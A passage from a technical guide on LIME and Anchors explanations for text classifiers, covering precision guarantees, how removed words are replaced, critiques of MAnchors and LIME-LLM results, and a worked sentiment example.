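The algorithm needs more texts than this because its intervals are wider, as they have to hold for many candidates and after every update. Rules just above or below the threshold still take many more texts to judge than rules far from it. The divergence also reduces the number of texts needed for rules that almost always keep the label. A standard interval based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for how little such outcomes vary, would need about 600 texts instead of 59 for the first row.

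Ribeiro and colleagues report that their explanations took from a few seconds to a few minutes. They acknowledge that some comparisons can require a very large number of samples, and suggest raising the tolerance or δ, or setting a fixed maximum. They did not study how sensitive the results are to B, ε and δ.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers a rule's precision under the chosen perturbations, not on all real text that contains the anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues describe their example more broadly, saying that if a sentence contains "not" and "bad", the model will predict "positive" with a probability of at least 0.95. But they sampled only sentences with the same length as "This movie is not bad" and the two words in the same places. "This movie is bad and not even funny" also contains both words, but the search didn't test the model on sentences like it.

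How well an anchor carries over to new inputs depends on how closely the perturbations resemble them. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on three datasets in table form, about income, reoffending and loans, with three models for each. They computed anchors on one part of the data and applied them to another. When an anchor applied to a new row, it predicted the model's output correctly in 93.4% to 99.7% of cases on average, depending on the dataset and model. LIME's weights, applied to every new row, were correct in 65.7% to 81.0%. In these experiments, however, the perturbed rows took their values from real rows. A sentence in which placeholders or random substitutes have replaced half of the words is much less like the texts a user will meet next, so these figures can't be assumed to hold for language models. (Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a study with human users, which the section on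 question answering describes.)

The guarantee doesn't extend to coverage either. The search is meant to find the anchor with the largest coverage, but it examines only a small fraction of all rules and may miss a shorter anchor.

Papers also define coverage differently. Ribeiro and colleagues measure it on perturbed texts, where a four-word anchor has a coverage of about 0.06 if each word is kept half the time. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, define it as the share of documents in a collection that contain the anchor. They report a coverage of 0.12 for the anchor "great", "not", "bad" and "fine" in a restaurant review, which can't be compared with the 0.06 figure.

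### Long, empty and conflicting anchors

Some predictions have no short anchor. When an input is close to the model's decision boundary, almost any edit changes the label, and only a long rule can prevent this. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a person to whom a model assigns a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000 a year. The anchor contains nine of the person's twelve attributes, so it applies to hardly anyone else. Users can correctly conclude from it that the prediction is fragile, but they learn little else. For such cases, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME's weights may be more informative, although users may still apply them too widely. Predictions of very rare classes can also require long anchors.

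At the other extreme, an anchor can be empty. According to the documentation of Alibi, a Python library that includes Anchors, this happens when the label almost never changes, however the text is altered. It is typical of models trained on data in which one class is far more common than the others. Individual words may still affect the model's output, but none is needed to keep the label at the required precision.

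A similar problem affects anchors that are not empty. Suppose the model labels 94% of all perturbed texts "positive". Any word that raises this share slightly above 95% is then an anchor, although it contributes almost nothing. A precision of 0.96 therefore means little unless the reader also knows the precision of the empty rule. Estimating the latter takes at most a few hundred extra queries. Alibi also stores the precision after each word added to the anchor, which shows how much that word contributed.

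Anchors from different texts can contradict each other. In examples from Ribeiro and colleagues, "not" and "bad" guarantee "positive", while "not" and "good" guarantee "negative". The sentence "It's not bad, but it's not good" satisfies both rules. Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely, partly because every anchor has a high precision. This argument is weak for text, since each precision holds only for variations of the sentence the anchor came from, and the new sentence is not a variation of either original. They sensibly advise warning the user about a conflict, investigating the input and perhaps raising t.

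Outputs with many parts are harder still, because the search requires a yes/no outcome. Ribeiro and colleagues handle this by explaining one feature of the output at a time. For an English–Portuguese translation system, they asked which English words guarantee that the translation contains "Esta", one of the Portuguese words for "this". In "This is the question we must address", the anchor was "This", "is" and "question". It includes "question" because the Portuguese translation of that word is feminine, and a masculine noun would require "Este". The anchor explains only this one word of the translation. They considered explaining a complete structured output an open problem, for other methods as well as Anchors. Even when a model only assigns several labels to a text, it is unclear whether to explain each label separately or the whole set at once.

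### How the text implementation behaves

The official code differs from the 2018 paper. Lopardo and colleagues examined the version available in February 2023 and found that, by default, it replaces words with the token "UNK" rather than with similar words. Each word outside the rule has a one-half chance of being replaced, independently of the others. The code also looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the largest coverage, because coverage can take a lot of computation.

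To find out what this procedure returns, they analysed an idealised version that checks every possible rule. It selects the shortest rule with a precision of at least 0.95, breaking ties by highest precision. They studied classifiers that take TF-IDF values as input. Such classifiers ignore word order and treat "UNK" as a missing word.

On short restaurant reviews, averaging 11 words, the idealised version and the official code returned similar anchors. Lopardo and colleagues measured the overlap as the number of words in both anchors divided by the number in either. It was between 0.87 and 1 for five kinds of model. On Yelp reviews, which averaged 133 words, it fell to 0.68 for one model. Results are less stable on long texts because the official code's approximate search has many more rules to choose from.

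#### Repeated words

An important word can disappear from the anchor simply because it occurs too often. Lopardo and colleagues used a classifier that says "positive" only if a review contains both "very" and "good". For a review with one "very" and one "good", the anchor correctly contains both. Now suppose "very" occurs m times. Anchors replaces each occurrence separately, so the chance that all of them disappear is 1/2^m. If the rule contains only "good", its precision is 1 − 1/2^m:

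- With four occurrences of "very", the precision is 0.94. This is below 0.95, so the anchor needs "very" as well.
- With five occurrences, the precision is 0.97. The anchor is "good" alone.

The same classifier still requires "very", but in 100 runs of the official code, the word usually dropped out of the anchor once it occurred five times, as the theory predicts. By default, LIME avoids this problem by deleting all occurrences of a word together.

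Readers of an anchor for a long text should therefore check which words occur five or more times. Raising t to 0.99 moves the limit from four occurrences to six but doesn't remove it. A more direct test is to delete every occurrence of the suspected word and query the model again.

#### Several sufficient sets

An anchor is one sufficient set of words, and there may be others. Lopardo and colleagues also analysed a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains "good" or contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, the idealised version of Anchors always returns "good" alone, because it is the shorter rule. "Good" is sufficient, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the prediction depends on it. If "good" is deleted, "not" and "bad" keep the label positive.

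#### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier adds up a contribution from each word and a constant, and says "positive" if the total is above zero. Lopardo and colleagues showed that, for long texts and under some technical conditions, the anchor contains only words that push towards the predicted label. It takes them in order of

coefficient × inverse document frequency,

where the second factor is the part of TF-IDF that is larger for words found in fewer documents. The search adds words from the top of this list until the precision reaches 0.95. The number of times a word occurs in the text plays no role in the order, although it does affect the classifier's score.

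A small example shows the effect of stopping there. Suppose the constant is −1, "superb" adds 3, "funny" adds 2, eight minor words add 0.5 each and another eight subtract 0.5 each. The complete text scores 4. If each word is kept with probability one half, the precision is 0.71 for the empty rule, 0.89 for "funny" and 0.98 for "superb", so the anchor is "superb". It omits "funny", the second most important word, and gives no information about the words that count against the label. If the constant is −2 instead, the precision of "superb" falls to 0.89 and the anchor includes "funny" as well. Whether a word appears in the anchor can thus depend on how far the text scores above the classifier's threshold.

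Lopardo and colleagues tested the predicted order with the official code and logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its total into a probability. They compared each anchor with the same number of words from the top of the list, using the same measure of overlap as before.

| Reviews | All positive predictions | Probability of "positive" below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.69 | 0.82 |
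| Yelp | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| IMDB | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The low values for all predictions come largely from texts that are easy for the model. Many rules then reach 0.95, and the code picks among them more or less at random instead of taking the most precise. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) note in a shorter companion paper, *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, that the official code is not designed to output the best anchor. So when a model is very confident, the search may have chosen an anchor's words more by chance than for their importance. Running the search several times will show this, because the anchor will change between runs.

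An anchor can even include, by chance, a word that the model ignores. The idealised version of Anchors never includes such a word, because dropping it gives a shorter rule with the same precision. But when Lopardo and colleagues set the coefficient of "indie" to zero and ran the official code 100 times, the word still appeared in four anchors. They suspect that the approximate search is the cause, and the tie in the "not bad" example shows one way this can happen.

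Neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers showed a similar pattern when each word's gradient was used in place of its coefficient. For restaurant reviews, the overlap averaged between 0.68 and 0.76. These networks also received TF-IDF values, which don't record word order. The results are therefore weak evidence about BERT or a chat model, in which the effect of "not" depends on what follows it.

### Reusing rules to save queries

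The number of queries becomes a practical obstacle with a large language model. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, measured an average of 513 seconds per explanation for sentiment predictions by the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Their method reduces this time by storing unfinished rules from earlier explanations and adapting them to new texts.

For the first texts, MAnchors runs the ordinary search. It also stores the rule that the search had reached at a precision of about 0.8, before it became specific to that text. When a new text arrives, the method looks for the most similar text in its memory. If the similarity is high enough, it proceeds in two stages:

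1. It replaces each word in the stored rule with the most similar word in the new text. A rule containing "best" from a film review might become a rule containing "nice" for "He was really nice today and helped me a lot". A small number of queries then removes words that contribute little.
2. It continues the ordinary search from this rule, adding words until the precision reaches 0.95.

If no stored text is similar enough, MAnchors runs the full search and adds the result to its memory.

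| Model and texts | Anchors | MAnchors | Speed-up | Fewer samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, film reviews | 513 s | 59 s | 8.74× | 87% |
| Gemma-2-2B, film reviews | 270 s | 59 s | 4.56× | 78% |
| Gemma-2-2B, news topics | 259 s | 89 s | 2.91× | 66% |
| Random forest, film reviews | 32 s | 19 s | 1.69× | 32% |

MAnchors helps most when each query is slow and there are many texts to explain. Its memory starts empty and takes up to 100 texts per category to fill, so it is no faster than Anchors for explaining a single prediction.

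The adapted rule still has to pass the usual precision test, so a poor match can't lower the required precision. But it can make the rule longer, because the search keeps its starting words and adds others. For Llama 3, the average anchor grew from 4.34 to 5.39 words and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. For Gemma on film reviews, coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13. Some words may be in the anchor because they resemble words from another text, which matters to users who care about which words it contains and not just about getting one quickly.

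Yu and colleagues ran both methods with δ = 0.6, which by their paper's definition requires only 40% confidence that an anchor reaches the precision threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues required 95%. At 95%, both methods would need more queries, and the speed-up could be different.

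## Choosing what replaces a removed word

By default, LIME puts nothing in place of a removed word and the official Anchors code inserts "UNK", but both can also insert other words. LIME's weights and an anchor's precision come entirely from the model's outputs on the perturbed texts, so the choice of replacement can change the explanation.

### Why damaged text is a problem

Deleting half the words of a sentence usually produces out-of-distribution text, unlike the model's training data. The model still returns a probability for this text, and LIME fits the surrogate to that probability as it would to any other.

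The "not bad" classifier gives the fragment "This movie is" a 0.6 probability of being positive. With equal sample weights, the surrogate gave "not" a weight of 0.30 and "bad" a weight of 0. If another classifier gave this fragment 0.2 but matched the first on the other three texts, "not" would get 0.50 and "bad" would get 0.20. The explanations would differ because of a fragment that hardly anyone would write, even though the classifiers' outputs match on both "This movie is not bad" and "This movie is bad".

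*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes where such differences can come from. Its hypothetical example is a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. The explanation replaces the word with BERT's mask token, the symbol that marks a hidden word. Training never paired this token with a label, so the classifier's output for it depends largely on the training settings and random starting values. Two copies of the classifier might give the mask token scores of 0.3 and 0.7. If both give "decent" 0.6, the word raises the score by 0.3 in the first copy and lowers it by 0.1 in the second.

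Each of these numbers is correct for its own copy. Hase and colleagues object that readers expect a word's weight to reflect what the model learned from its data, but these weights partly reflect chance.

### One sentence, five replacements

The table shows what can happen to "This movie is not bad" when "bad" is absent. The texts are invented examples.

| Replacement | Text the model might receive | Meaning of "absent" | Question the weight answers |
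|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | This movie is not | The text is one word shorter | What does having this word add to the text? |
| Placeholder token | This movie is not ___ | A symbol marks the position | How does the word compare with the symbol? |
| Similar word, same part of speech | This movie is not awful | A related word is there instead | Does it have to be this word? |
| Draw from a masked language model | This movie is not great | A word that fits the context is there instead | How does the word compare with what one would expect there? |
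| Infilling by a large language model | This movie is not worth seeing | New wording, written to instructions, is there instead | How does the word compare with that wording? |

Deletion is still the usual choice for LIME on text, according to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*. It needs no second model and adds no new content. The damage depends on the word. Deleting "not" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "bad" leaves a fragment. Deletion also moves all later words forward, which can affect a model that uses word positions.

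A placeholder keeps the other words in position but can itself change the score. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) give the example of a classifier that assigns "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with the padding token, which normally fills short texts up to a common length, lowers the probability to 0.890, but replacing it with "a" gives 0.977. This suggests that the padding token caused the drop, which could otherwise be taken as evidence that the comma supports the positive label.

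Kim and colleagues did not consider the mask token, because it does not appear in a sentiment classifier's own training. Hase and colleagues nevertheless found that accuracy fell least with the mask token and the attention mask, which makes the model ignore the removed positions. They compared five replacements on classifiers based on BERT and its variant RoBERTa, trained on two tasks with ten random seeds each, after removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. On film reviews, deleting the tokens lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than using the attention mask did. BERT's original training used the mask token throughout, which may explain why classifiers built on it lose relatively little accuracy when the token replaces words.

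Neither option is available for every model. Most chat models have no mask token, and an interface that accepts only text doesn't let the user set the attention mask. Training the model on masked texts as well reduces the problem further, but usually only the model's developers can do that.

In the Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced each removed word with a random word of the same part of speech, favoring words similar to the original. This preserves the sentence's length and most of its grammar, but not always its meaning. For example, one of their perturbed questions about a picture was "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

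Replacing a word with similar ones can also hide its importance. If "awful" and "terrible" replace "bad" in "not bad", the label may stay positive, and "bad" drops out of the anchor even though the prediction depends on a negative word following "not". Opposites such as "good" and "bad" often get high similarity scores too, because they occur in similar contexts. The precision of "not" alone then depends on how often each kind of substitute appears.

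### Averaging over likely words

Any single substitute may give an unusual score. Kim and colleagues therefore average over many substitutes, which they call input marginalisation. They hide the word, use BERT to assign a probability to every token that could fill the gap, and compute

score without the word = Σ p(v) × score of the text with v in the gap,

where the sum runs over the tokens v and p(v) is BERT's probability for v. The word's attribution is the difference between the log-odds, log₂(p/(1 − p)), of the original probability and those of the average.

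In the example with the comma, BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002. Inserting "not" lowers the classifier's probability of "positive" to 0.457 but lowers the average by only about 0.001. The comma gets almost no weight, as one would expect.

The average also changes what a weight means. In a review that calls a film "a bit disappointing", "bit" counts against the negative label, because "very" and other likely substitutes would make the sentence more negative. This weight is useful for understanding how the model responds to wording, but finding out what happens without "bit" requires deleting it.

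The method requires many queries. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and even after Kim and colleagues skipped those with a probability below 0.00001, an average of 791 remained per word. A 20-word sentence would need about 16,000 queries, roughly three times LIME's default.

Kim and colleagues reported that marginalisation gave better explanations than padding or unknown tokens. Their test replaced the highest-weighted words with BERT's suggestions and measured how quickly the classifier's probability fell. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with deletion added to the comparison, and marginalisation again scored best. But when the test deleted the words instead of replacing them, deletion scored best and marginalisation worst. Each version favours explanations produced by changing the text the way the test does, so neither can show which explanation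 is better.

They therefore turned to other tests, using BERT classifiers for film-review sentiment, for the logical relation between two sentences, and for questions about a paragraph:

- **Retraining:** They removed the highest-weighted 10%, 20% or 30% of words from the film reviews, either by deletion or by BERT replacement, and trained five new classifiers each time. If an explanation has found the important words, the new classifiers should be less accurate. Only one of the six comparisons showed a significant difference, and it favoured deletion (74.6% accuracy against 76.2%).
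- **Human highlights:** Deletion agreed better with the words that people had highlighted on all three tasks. On the long paragraphs, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.23 against 0.09.
- **Random classifier:** They overwrote the classifier's last layer with random values, which should change the explanation. On film reviews, 71% of the words changed sign under deletion and 62% under marginalisation.

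Pham and colleagues concluded that no evidence supported replacing single words with BERT's suggestions. Deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, so a replacement could recover little accuracy.

### Why predictable words get almost no weight

Marginalisation also has a built-in weakness. The original word is one of the candidates for the gap, and putting it back changes nothing. If BERT gives the original word a probability of q, then

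original score − average score = (1 − q) × (original score − average score with the other candidates).

For scores between 0 and 1, the difference can't exceed 1 − q. In "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979. Removing the word can therefore change the average by at most 0.02, even if the classifier relies on it completely. (Log-odds magnify small changes when the classifier is almost certain, but the weight still approaches zero as q approaches 1.)

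Pham and colleagues found that BERT's top guess for a removed word was the original word 49% of the time in film reviews, 59% in sentence pairs and 65% in the reading-comprehension texts. In these cases, BERT gave the original word an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86.

Phrases are especially affected. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", any two of the words "hot", "air" and "balloons" are enough for BERT to guess the third, so all three get almost no weight. When Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier three times, the weights of these words stayed near zero. The weights reflected how predictable the words were to BERT and were almost independent of the classifier.

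A weight near zero is a reasonable measure of how much a word adds to what the rest of the text already implies, but it doesn't reliably show whether the classifier uses the word. Excluding the original word from the average doesn't solve this problem, because the remaining candidates to replace "stepping" include "rolling" and "casting", which again produce unnatural text.

### Replacing many words at once

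LIME removes about half the words from a typical perturbed text, which does much more damage than removing one. Pham and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Change to the text | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One word replaced by BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Many words deleted, as in LIME | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

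Unnatural text doesn't account for the whole loss in the last row, since many of these texts have also lost the words that justified the label. But these texts also have more gaps for BERT to fill. Pham and colleagues filled every gap in LIME's perturbed texts with BERT's most likely token, using 1,000 texts per explanation. On film reviews, this improved LIME's results on three versions of the retraining test. In one version, classifiers retrained after the top 30% of words were deleted reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for ordinary LIME. In another, the difference at the same 30% was only 0.1 points.

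Agreement with human highlights did not improve (F1 fell from 0.568 to 0.557). The retraining test is also limited, because it shows which words a new classifier needs rather than which words the original one used. The results therefore favour BERT replacements in LIME, but not conclusively.

BERT can still restore a removed word, and the presence vector then has a 0 for a word that is in the text. If the model adds up word effects and BERT restores a word in half of the texts that should lack it, LIME's weight for that word is half as large as it should be. Users can detect this by counting how often BERT restores each word.

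Alibi's documentation describes two ways for the language model to fill several gaps in Anchors. Parallel filling chooses each word independently in a single pass, so two gaps that could hold "San Francisco" or "Los Angeles" might become "San Angeles". Filling the gaps one at a time avoids such clashes but takes more computation. Users can also limit the choice to the most likely words, or lower the temperature to favour them, which makes the perturbed texts more natural but less varied.

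### Infilling with a large language model

Large language models can fill several gaps with words that fit together. The earlier method LLiMe uses one to paraphrase the text freely. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object in *LIME-LLM* that a paraphrase may change vocabulary, syntax and tone at once, so a linear surrogate can't separate their effects on the score.

Their own method, LIME-LLM, keeps LIME's presence vectors. For each vector, the language model writes exactly one text, in which the kept words must stay the same and only the gaps may change. It receives one of two instructions:

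- A neutral infill should preserve the predicted label. With "not" and "bad" removed, it might produce "This movie is really good".
- A boundary infill should push the prediction towards another label, for example with "This movie is painfully dull".

LIME-LLM has Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 texts for each input in a single call, ten of each kind. It then fits a linear surrogate to the classifier's scores on those texts, as LIME does.

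Mihaila and colleagues tested it on 50 inputs from each of three datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) and CoLA (here only ungrammatical sentences). BERT classifiers had labelled every input correctly. The researchers compared each method's word weights with human rationales, the words people marked as reasons for the label. They scored the match with ROC-AUC, the probability that a word inside the rationale gets a higher weight than a word outside it. Random weights score about 0.5.

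| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP (averages a word's effect over many deletions) | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients (needs the model's internals) | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scores highest on every dataset, and Mihaila and colleagues report improvements over LIME of 34% on SST-2 and 135% on CoLA. But LIME's score on CoLA is 0.255, far below chance. It gave words that people had marked a lower weight than unmarked words in about three quarters of the comparisons. Reversing LIME's ranking would therefore give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's 0.598.

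One possible explanation is that LIME's weights described the wrong label. The LIME package explains label 1 unless the user chooses another, and in CoLA that label is "acceptable". Words that make a sentence ungrammatical would then get negative weights and rank last. In SST-2, label 1 is "positive", which is correct for half of the balanced test set, so the score would average out near 0.5. Mihaila and colleagues don't state which label they explained or whether they ranked words by signed or absolute weight, so this is a guess. They also give LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, but the package's default for text is 25, applied to cosine distances multiplied by 100 (equivalent to 0.25 on unscaled distances). Until these points are clear, the reported gains over LIME are not reliable evidence.

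The lead over Integrated Gradients doesn't depend on LIME's score, but it is only 0.016 on SST-2 and 0.058 on CoLA, with 50 inputs from each dataset.

Agreement with human rationales also measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The main text of *LIME-LLM* describes the rationales for SST-2 and CoLA as human annotations, but according to the appendix, a language model generated them and people verified them. That model was an earlier version of Claude, so some of the agreement might reflect tendencies that the two versions share.

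Twenty texts is also a very small sample. A surrogate for a sentence with 20 distinct words has 21 unknown values, including the intercept, so 20 scores can't determine them without a penalty on large weights. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) found ordinary LIME unstable with small samples and questioned using even 500 texts. Carefully chosen texts may be more informative than random ones, but users should repeat the procedure before trusting the ranking of the words.

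### The case against fluent replacements

A fluent substitute keeps the text natural but brings its own meaning. If "dull" replaces "bad", the score reflects the effect of "dull" as well as the absence of "bad". This may be why averaging over BERT's suggestions was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best replacement in the experiment by Hase and colleagues. They interpret the lower accuracy as a sign of out-of-distribution text, but substitutes that suggest another label would also reduce accuracy.

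For boundary infills, LIME-LLM is more likely to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and then prompts the language model to fill the gaps so that the label changes. The masked words may get large weights partly because the texts without them were written to lower the score.

The choice of replacement model and its training also affect the result. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the weight of "film" in one explanation fell from 0.256 to 0.007, although the classifier had not changed. Mihaila and colleagues measured an SST-2 score of 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 0.578 with GPT-4.1. Language models may also refuse to write some texts. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain inputs, which Mihaila and colleagues attribute to safety filters.

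### Choosing a replacement and reporting it

The replacement should produce the kind of text that the question is about:

- To find out what happens when a single word is missing, delete it.
- For LIME with a BERT-style classifier, try the model's own mask token or BERT replacements, since deleting many words does the most damage.
- For an anchor that should apply to new sentences, use similar words or a masked language model. High precision on texts full of "UNK" says little about real sentences.
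- To compare the original with other wordings, or when deletion destroys the property being judged, such as grammar, use a large language model and read its texts before fitting anything to them.

It helps to repeat the explanation with a second replacement, as with a second kernel width, and to report both results if a word's sign or approximate rank changes. One extra query, on a text made up only of placeholders, shows whether placeholders are neutral for the model. A 0.95 probability of "positive" for that text would mean that they are not neutral.

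A published explanation should name the replacement and include a few perturbed texts with their scores. If a language model wrote the replacements, readers also need its name and version, the prompt or sampling settings, the number of texts, and whether it could put the original word back.

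## Explaining a sentiment label

A sentiment classifier is the easiest case for LIME and Anchors because it already returns one probability per label. A full run on one review has five steps:

1. Query the model on the unchanged review and record its label and probability.
2. Choose the scale of the target score and the unit of text to remove.
3. Run LIME for a named label, and store the presence vectors and scores.
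4. Run Anchors on the same review, with the same units and, if possible, the same replacement for removed words.
5. Compare the two outputs, and query the model again wherever they seem to disagree.

The example is an invented review: "A slow plot and old jokes, but the acting is superb and the music is superb." An imaginary classifier gives it 3 points for each "superb", −2 for "slow", −1 for "old" and 0 for every other word, then adds a constant of −0.5. The total is 2.5, which the classifier converts to a probability of 0.924 for "positive" using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)). Because we know how this classifier works, we can check both explanations against it.

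### Probability or log-odds

The total of 2.5 is the log-odds of the positive label, log(p/(1 − p)). LIME can explain either the probability or the log-odds, depending on which the user's scoring function returns.

In this classifier, "slow" always lowers the log-odds by 2, but its effect on the probability depends on the rest of the review. SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a tutorial for another attribution library, converts a transformer's probabilities to log-odds for this reason. The tutorial's classifier gives two reviews probabilities of 0.924 and 0.982 for the same label, a difference of only 0.06 in probability but 1.5 in log-odds.

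The log-odds and probability scales differ most when the model is almost certain. The table shows how removing a word that contributes 2 points of log-odds changes the probability.

| Probability with the word | Probability without it | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.006 |

A probability of 0.999 is saturated, meaning that removing one word barely changes it, so even an important word gets a tiny weight. LIME reduces this problem somewhat because it also uses texts with many words removed, and the model may be less certain about those. If the model stays certain, all the bars in the chart will be short.

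In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) describe a classifier that labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. In LIME's explanation of the probability, each of the five words displayed had a weight below 0.04 in magnitude, and the intercept was 0.91. Replacing three of those words produced "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which the classifier labelled negative. Nobody would have expected this change from such small weights. Saturation may be only part of the reason, since the new words have their own meanings and LIME had only measured the effect of removing the old ones.

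Log-odds, however, can exaggerate small changes in probability. A change from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds but makes no practical difference to most users. If the interface rounds a probability to 1, the log-odds are infinite, so the scoring function needs a cap. Users with access to the model's raw scores can avoid the rounding, because the log-odds for a two-label softmax classifier equal one label's raw score minus the other's. For confident predictions, it is reasonable to explain the log-odds and report the probabilities next to the weights.

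Anchors gives the same result on either scale, because it only checks whether the label changes.

### Words or tokens

Transformers split rare words into fragments, so "bittersweet" might reach the model as "bitter" and "sweet". LIME can remove whole words before the model splits the text, or it can remove the fragments. ferret, a Python library for explaining transformers, uses LIME to remove fragments. It converts the review into the model's token IDs, passes them to LIME as if each ID were a word, and has LIME return a weight for every token.

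Whole words are usually a better choice than tokens for explaining sentiment. Removing "bitter" from "bittersweet" leaves "sweet", which has a different sentiment, so the weight of "bitter" partly measures the effect of a word the reviewer never wrote. Adding the weights of the two fragments doesn't reliably fix this, because the sum is still based on texts that contain only one of them. Token weights are more useful to someone who suspects that splitting words causes an error.

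Grouping too many words together can hide their individual effects. In an example from the SHAP tutorial, the words "which is clever but" share a single value of 0.009, which could combine a positive effect of "clever" with a negative effect of "but" that cancels it out.

### Running LIME

The table shows LIME's output for the invented review at the default kernel width, calculated for a very large sample and without the ridge penalty.

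| Word | Classifier's points | LIME weight, log-odds | LIME weight, probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 3 per occurrence | 6 | 0.84 |
| "slow" | −2 | −2 | −0.11 |
| "old" | −1 | −1 | −0.06 |
| Each of the other nine | 0 | 0 | about 0 |

On the log-odds scale, LIME recovers the classifier exactly because both the classifier and the surrogate add up points. On the probability scale, LIME still ranks the words correctly, but "superb" outweighs "slow" by almost 8 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. A transformer doesn't just add up points, so LIME's weights for it will be approximate on both scales.

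#### Negative weights

The negative weight of "slow" means that the word lowers the score for "positive", the label that LIME is explaining. The model predicted that label despite the word. Deleting "slow" would raise the probability of "positive" from 0.924 to 0.989. Subtracting the word's weight of −0.11 from 0.924 gives about 1.03, which is too high for a probability. The surrogate can produce such values because it is a linear formula with no upper limit.

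Hase and Bansal's film-review classifier labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive. LIME gave "sucks" a weight of −0.23, while "funny", "moment" and the intercept added up to 1.04. According to this explanation, the model counted "sucks" against the film, but the other two words outweighed it. A developer trying to correct the prediction should therefore look at "funny" and "moment" first.

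#### Repeated words

LIME gives "superb" a weight of 6 because it deletes both occurrences together. Deleting only one lowers the log-odds to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38, which changes the label to "negative". The positive label depends on both occurrences, which a chart with a single bar for the word can't show.

If the user tells LIME to treat occurrences separately, each "superb" gets a weight of 3. By default, the text sampler in ELI5 replaces all instances of a word at once, whereas DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around the original LIME code, treats them separately. Two people who report using "LIME with default settings" may therefore have measured different things.

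Even for a transformer, deleting all occurrences of a word together helps show whether the label depends on that word. When a word is repeated many times, deleting one occurrence may have almost no effect, even if deleting all of them would change the label.

For reviews in Urdu, Arabic, Persian or Hebrew, the user should also check that the chart displays the words correctly. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) found that LIME's and SHAP's default plots can garble right-to-left words beyond recognition, even though the weights remain valid.

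### Running Anchors on the same review

The table assumes the official code's default sampling, with a placeholder that has no effect on the imaginary classifier.

| Rule | Precision |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.63 |
| "slow" | 0.50 |
| One "superb" | 0.88 |
| Both occurrences of "superb" | 1.00 |

If the rule contains one "superb", the other remains in half of the perturbed texts, all of which are positive. In the other half, the label is negative only if "slow" and "old" both remain, which happens a quarter of the time. The precision is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875. This is below the usual threshold of 0.95, so the anchor consists of both occurrences of "superb".

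Adding "slow" to the empty rule lowers the precision, so the anchor leaves the word out and doesn't show that the reviewer complained.

Very confident predictions make the choice of anchor more random, and switching to log-odds can't help. For the ten-layer neural network that Lopardo and colleagues tested on IMDB film reviews, the overlap between the anchors and the gradient-based ranking averaged 0.55 for all positive predictions but 0.81 for those with a probability below 0.75.

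### Reading the two outputs together

Both explanations of the invented review are correct. LIME shows that "superb" raises the score and that "slow" and "old" lower it. Anchors shows that the two occurrences of "superb" are enough to keep the label, no matter how the other words change.

With a real model, we don't know the points behind the prediction, and LIME and Anchors often highlight different words. The table lists common patterns and a query that helps explain each one.

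| Pattern | Likely meaning | Next query |
|---|---|---|
| High LIME weight, in the anchor | The word supports the label and helps to secure it | Delete the word |
| High LIME weight, not in the anchor | Other words are enough to keep the label | Delete the anchor's words and keep this one |
| Negative LIME weight, not in the anchor | The model predicted the label despite the word | Delete the word and check that the score rises |
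| LIME weight near zero, in the anchor | The word matters only in combination with others, or the search picked it by chance | Repeat Anchors, then delete the word alone and with its neighbours |

A mismatch can also come from the methods' different default replacements. Running both with the same replacement rules this out.

### "Not bad" and "not good"

Ribeiro and colleagues used two short reviews to show how a correct LIME explanation can mislead. They trained an LSTM, a neural network that processes text one word at a time, to predict sentiment. It labelled "This movie is not bad" as positive and a sentence containing "not good" as negative.

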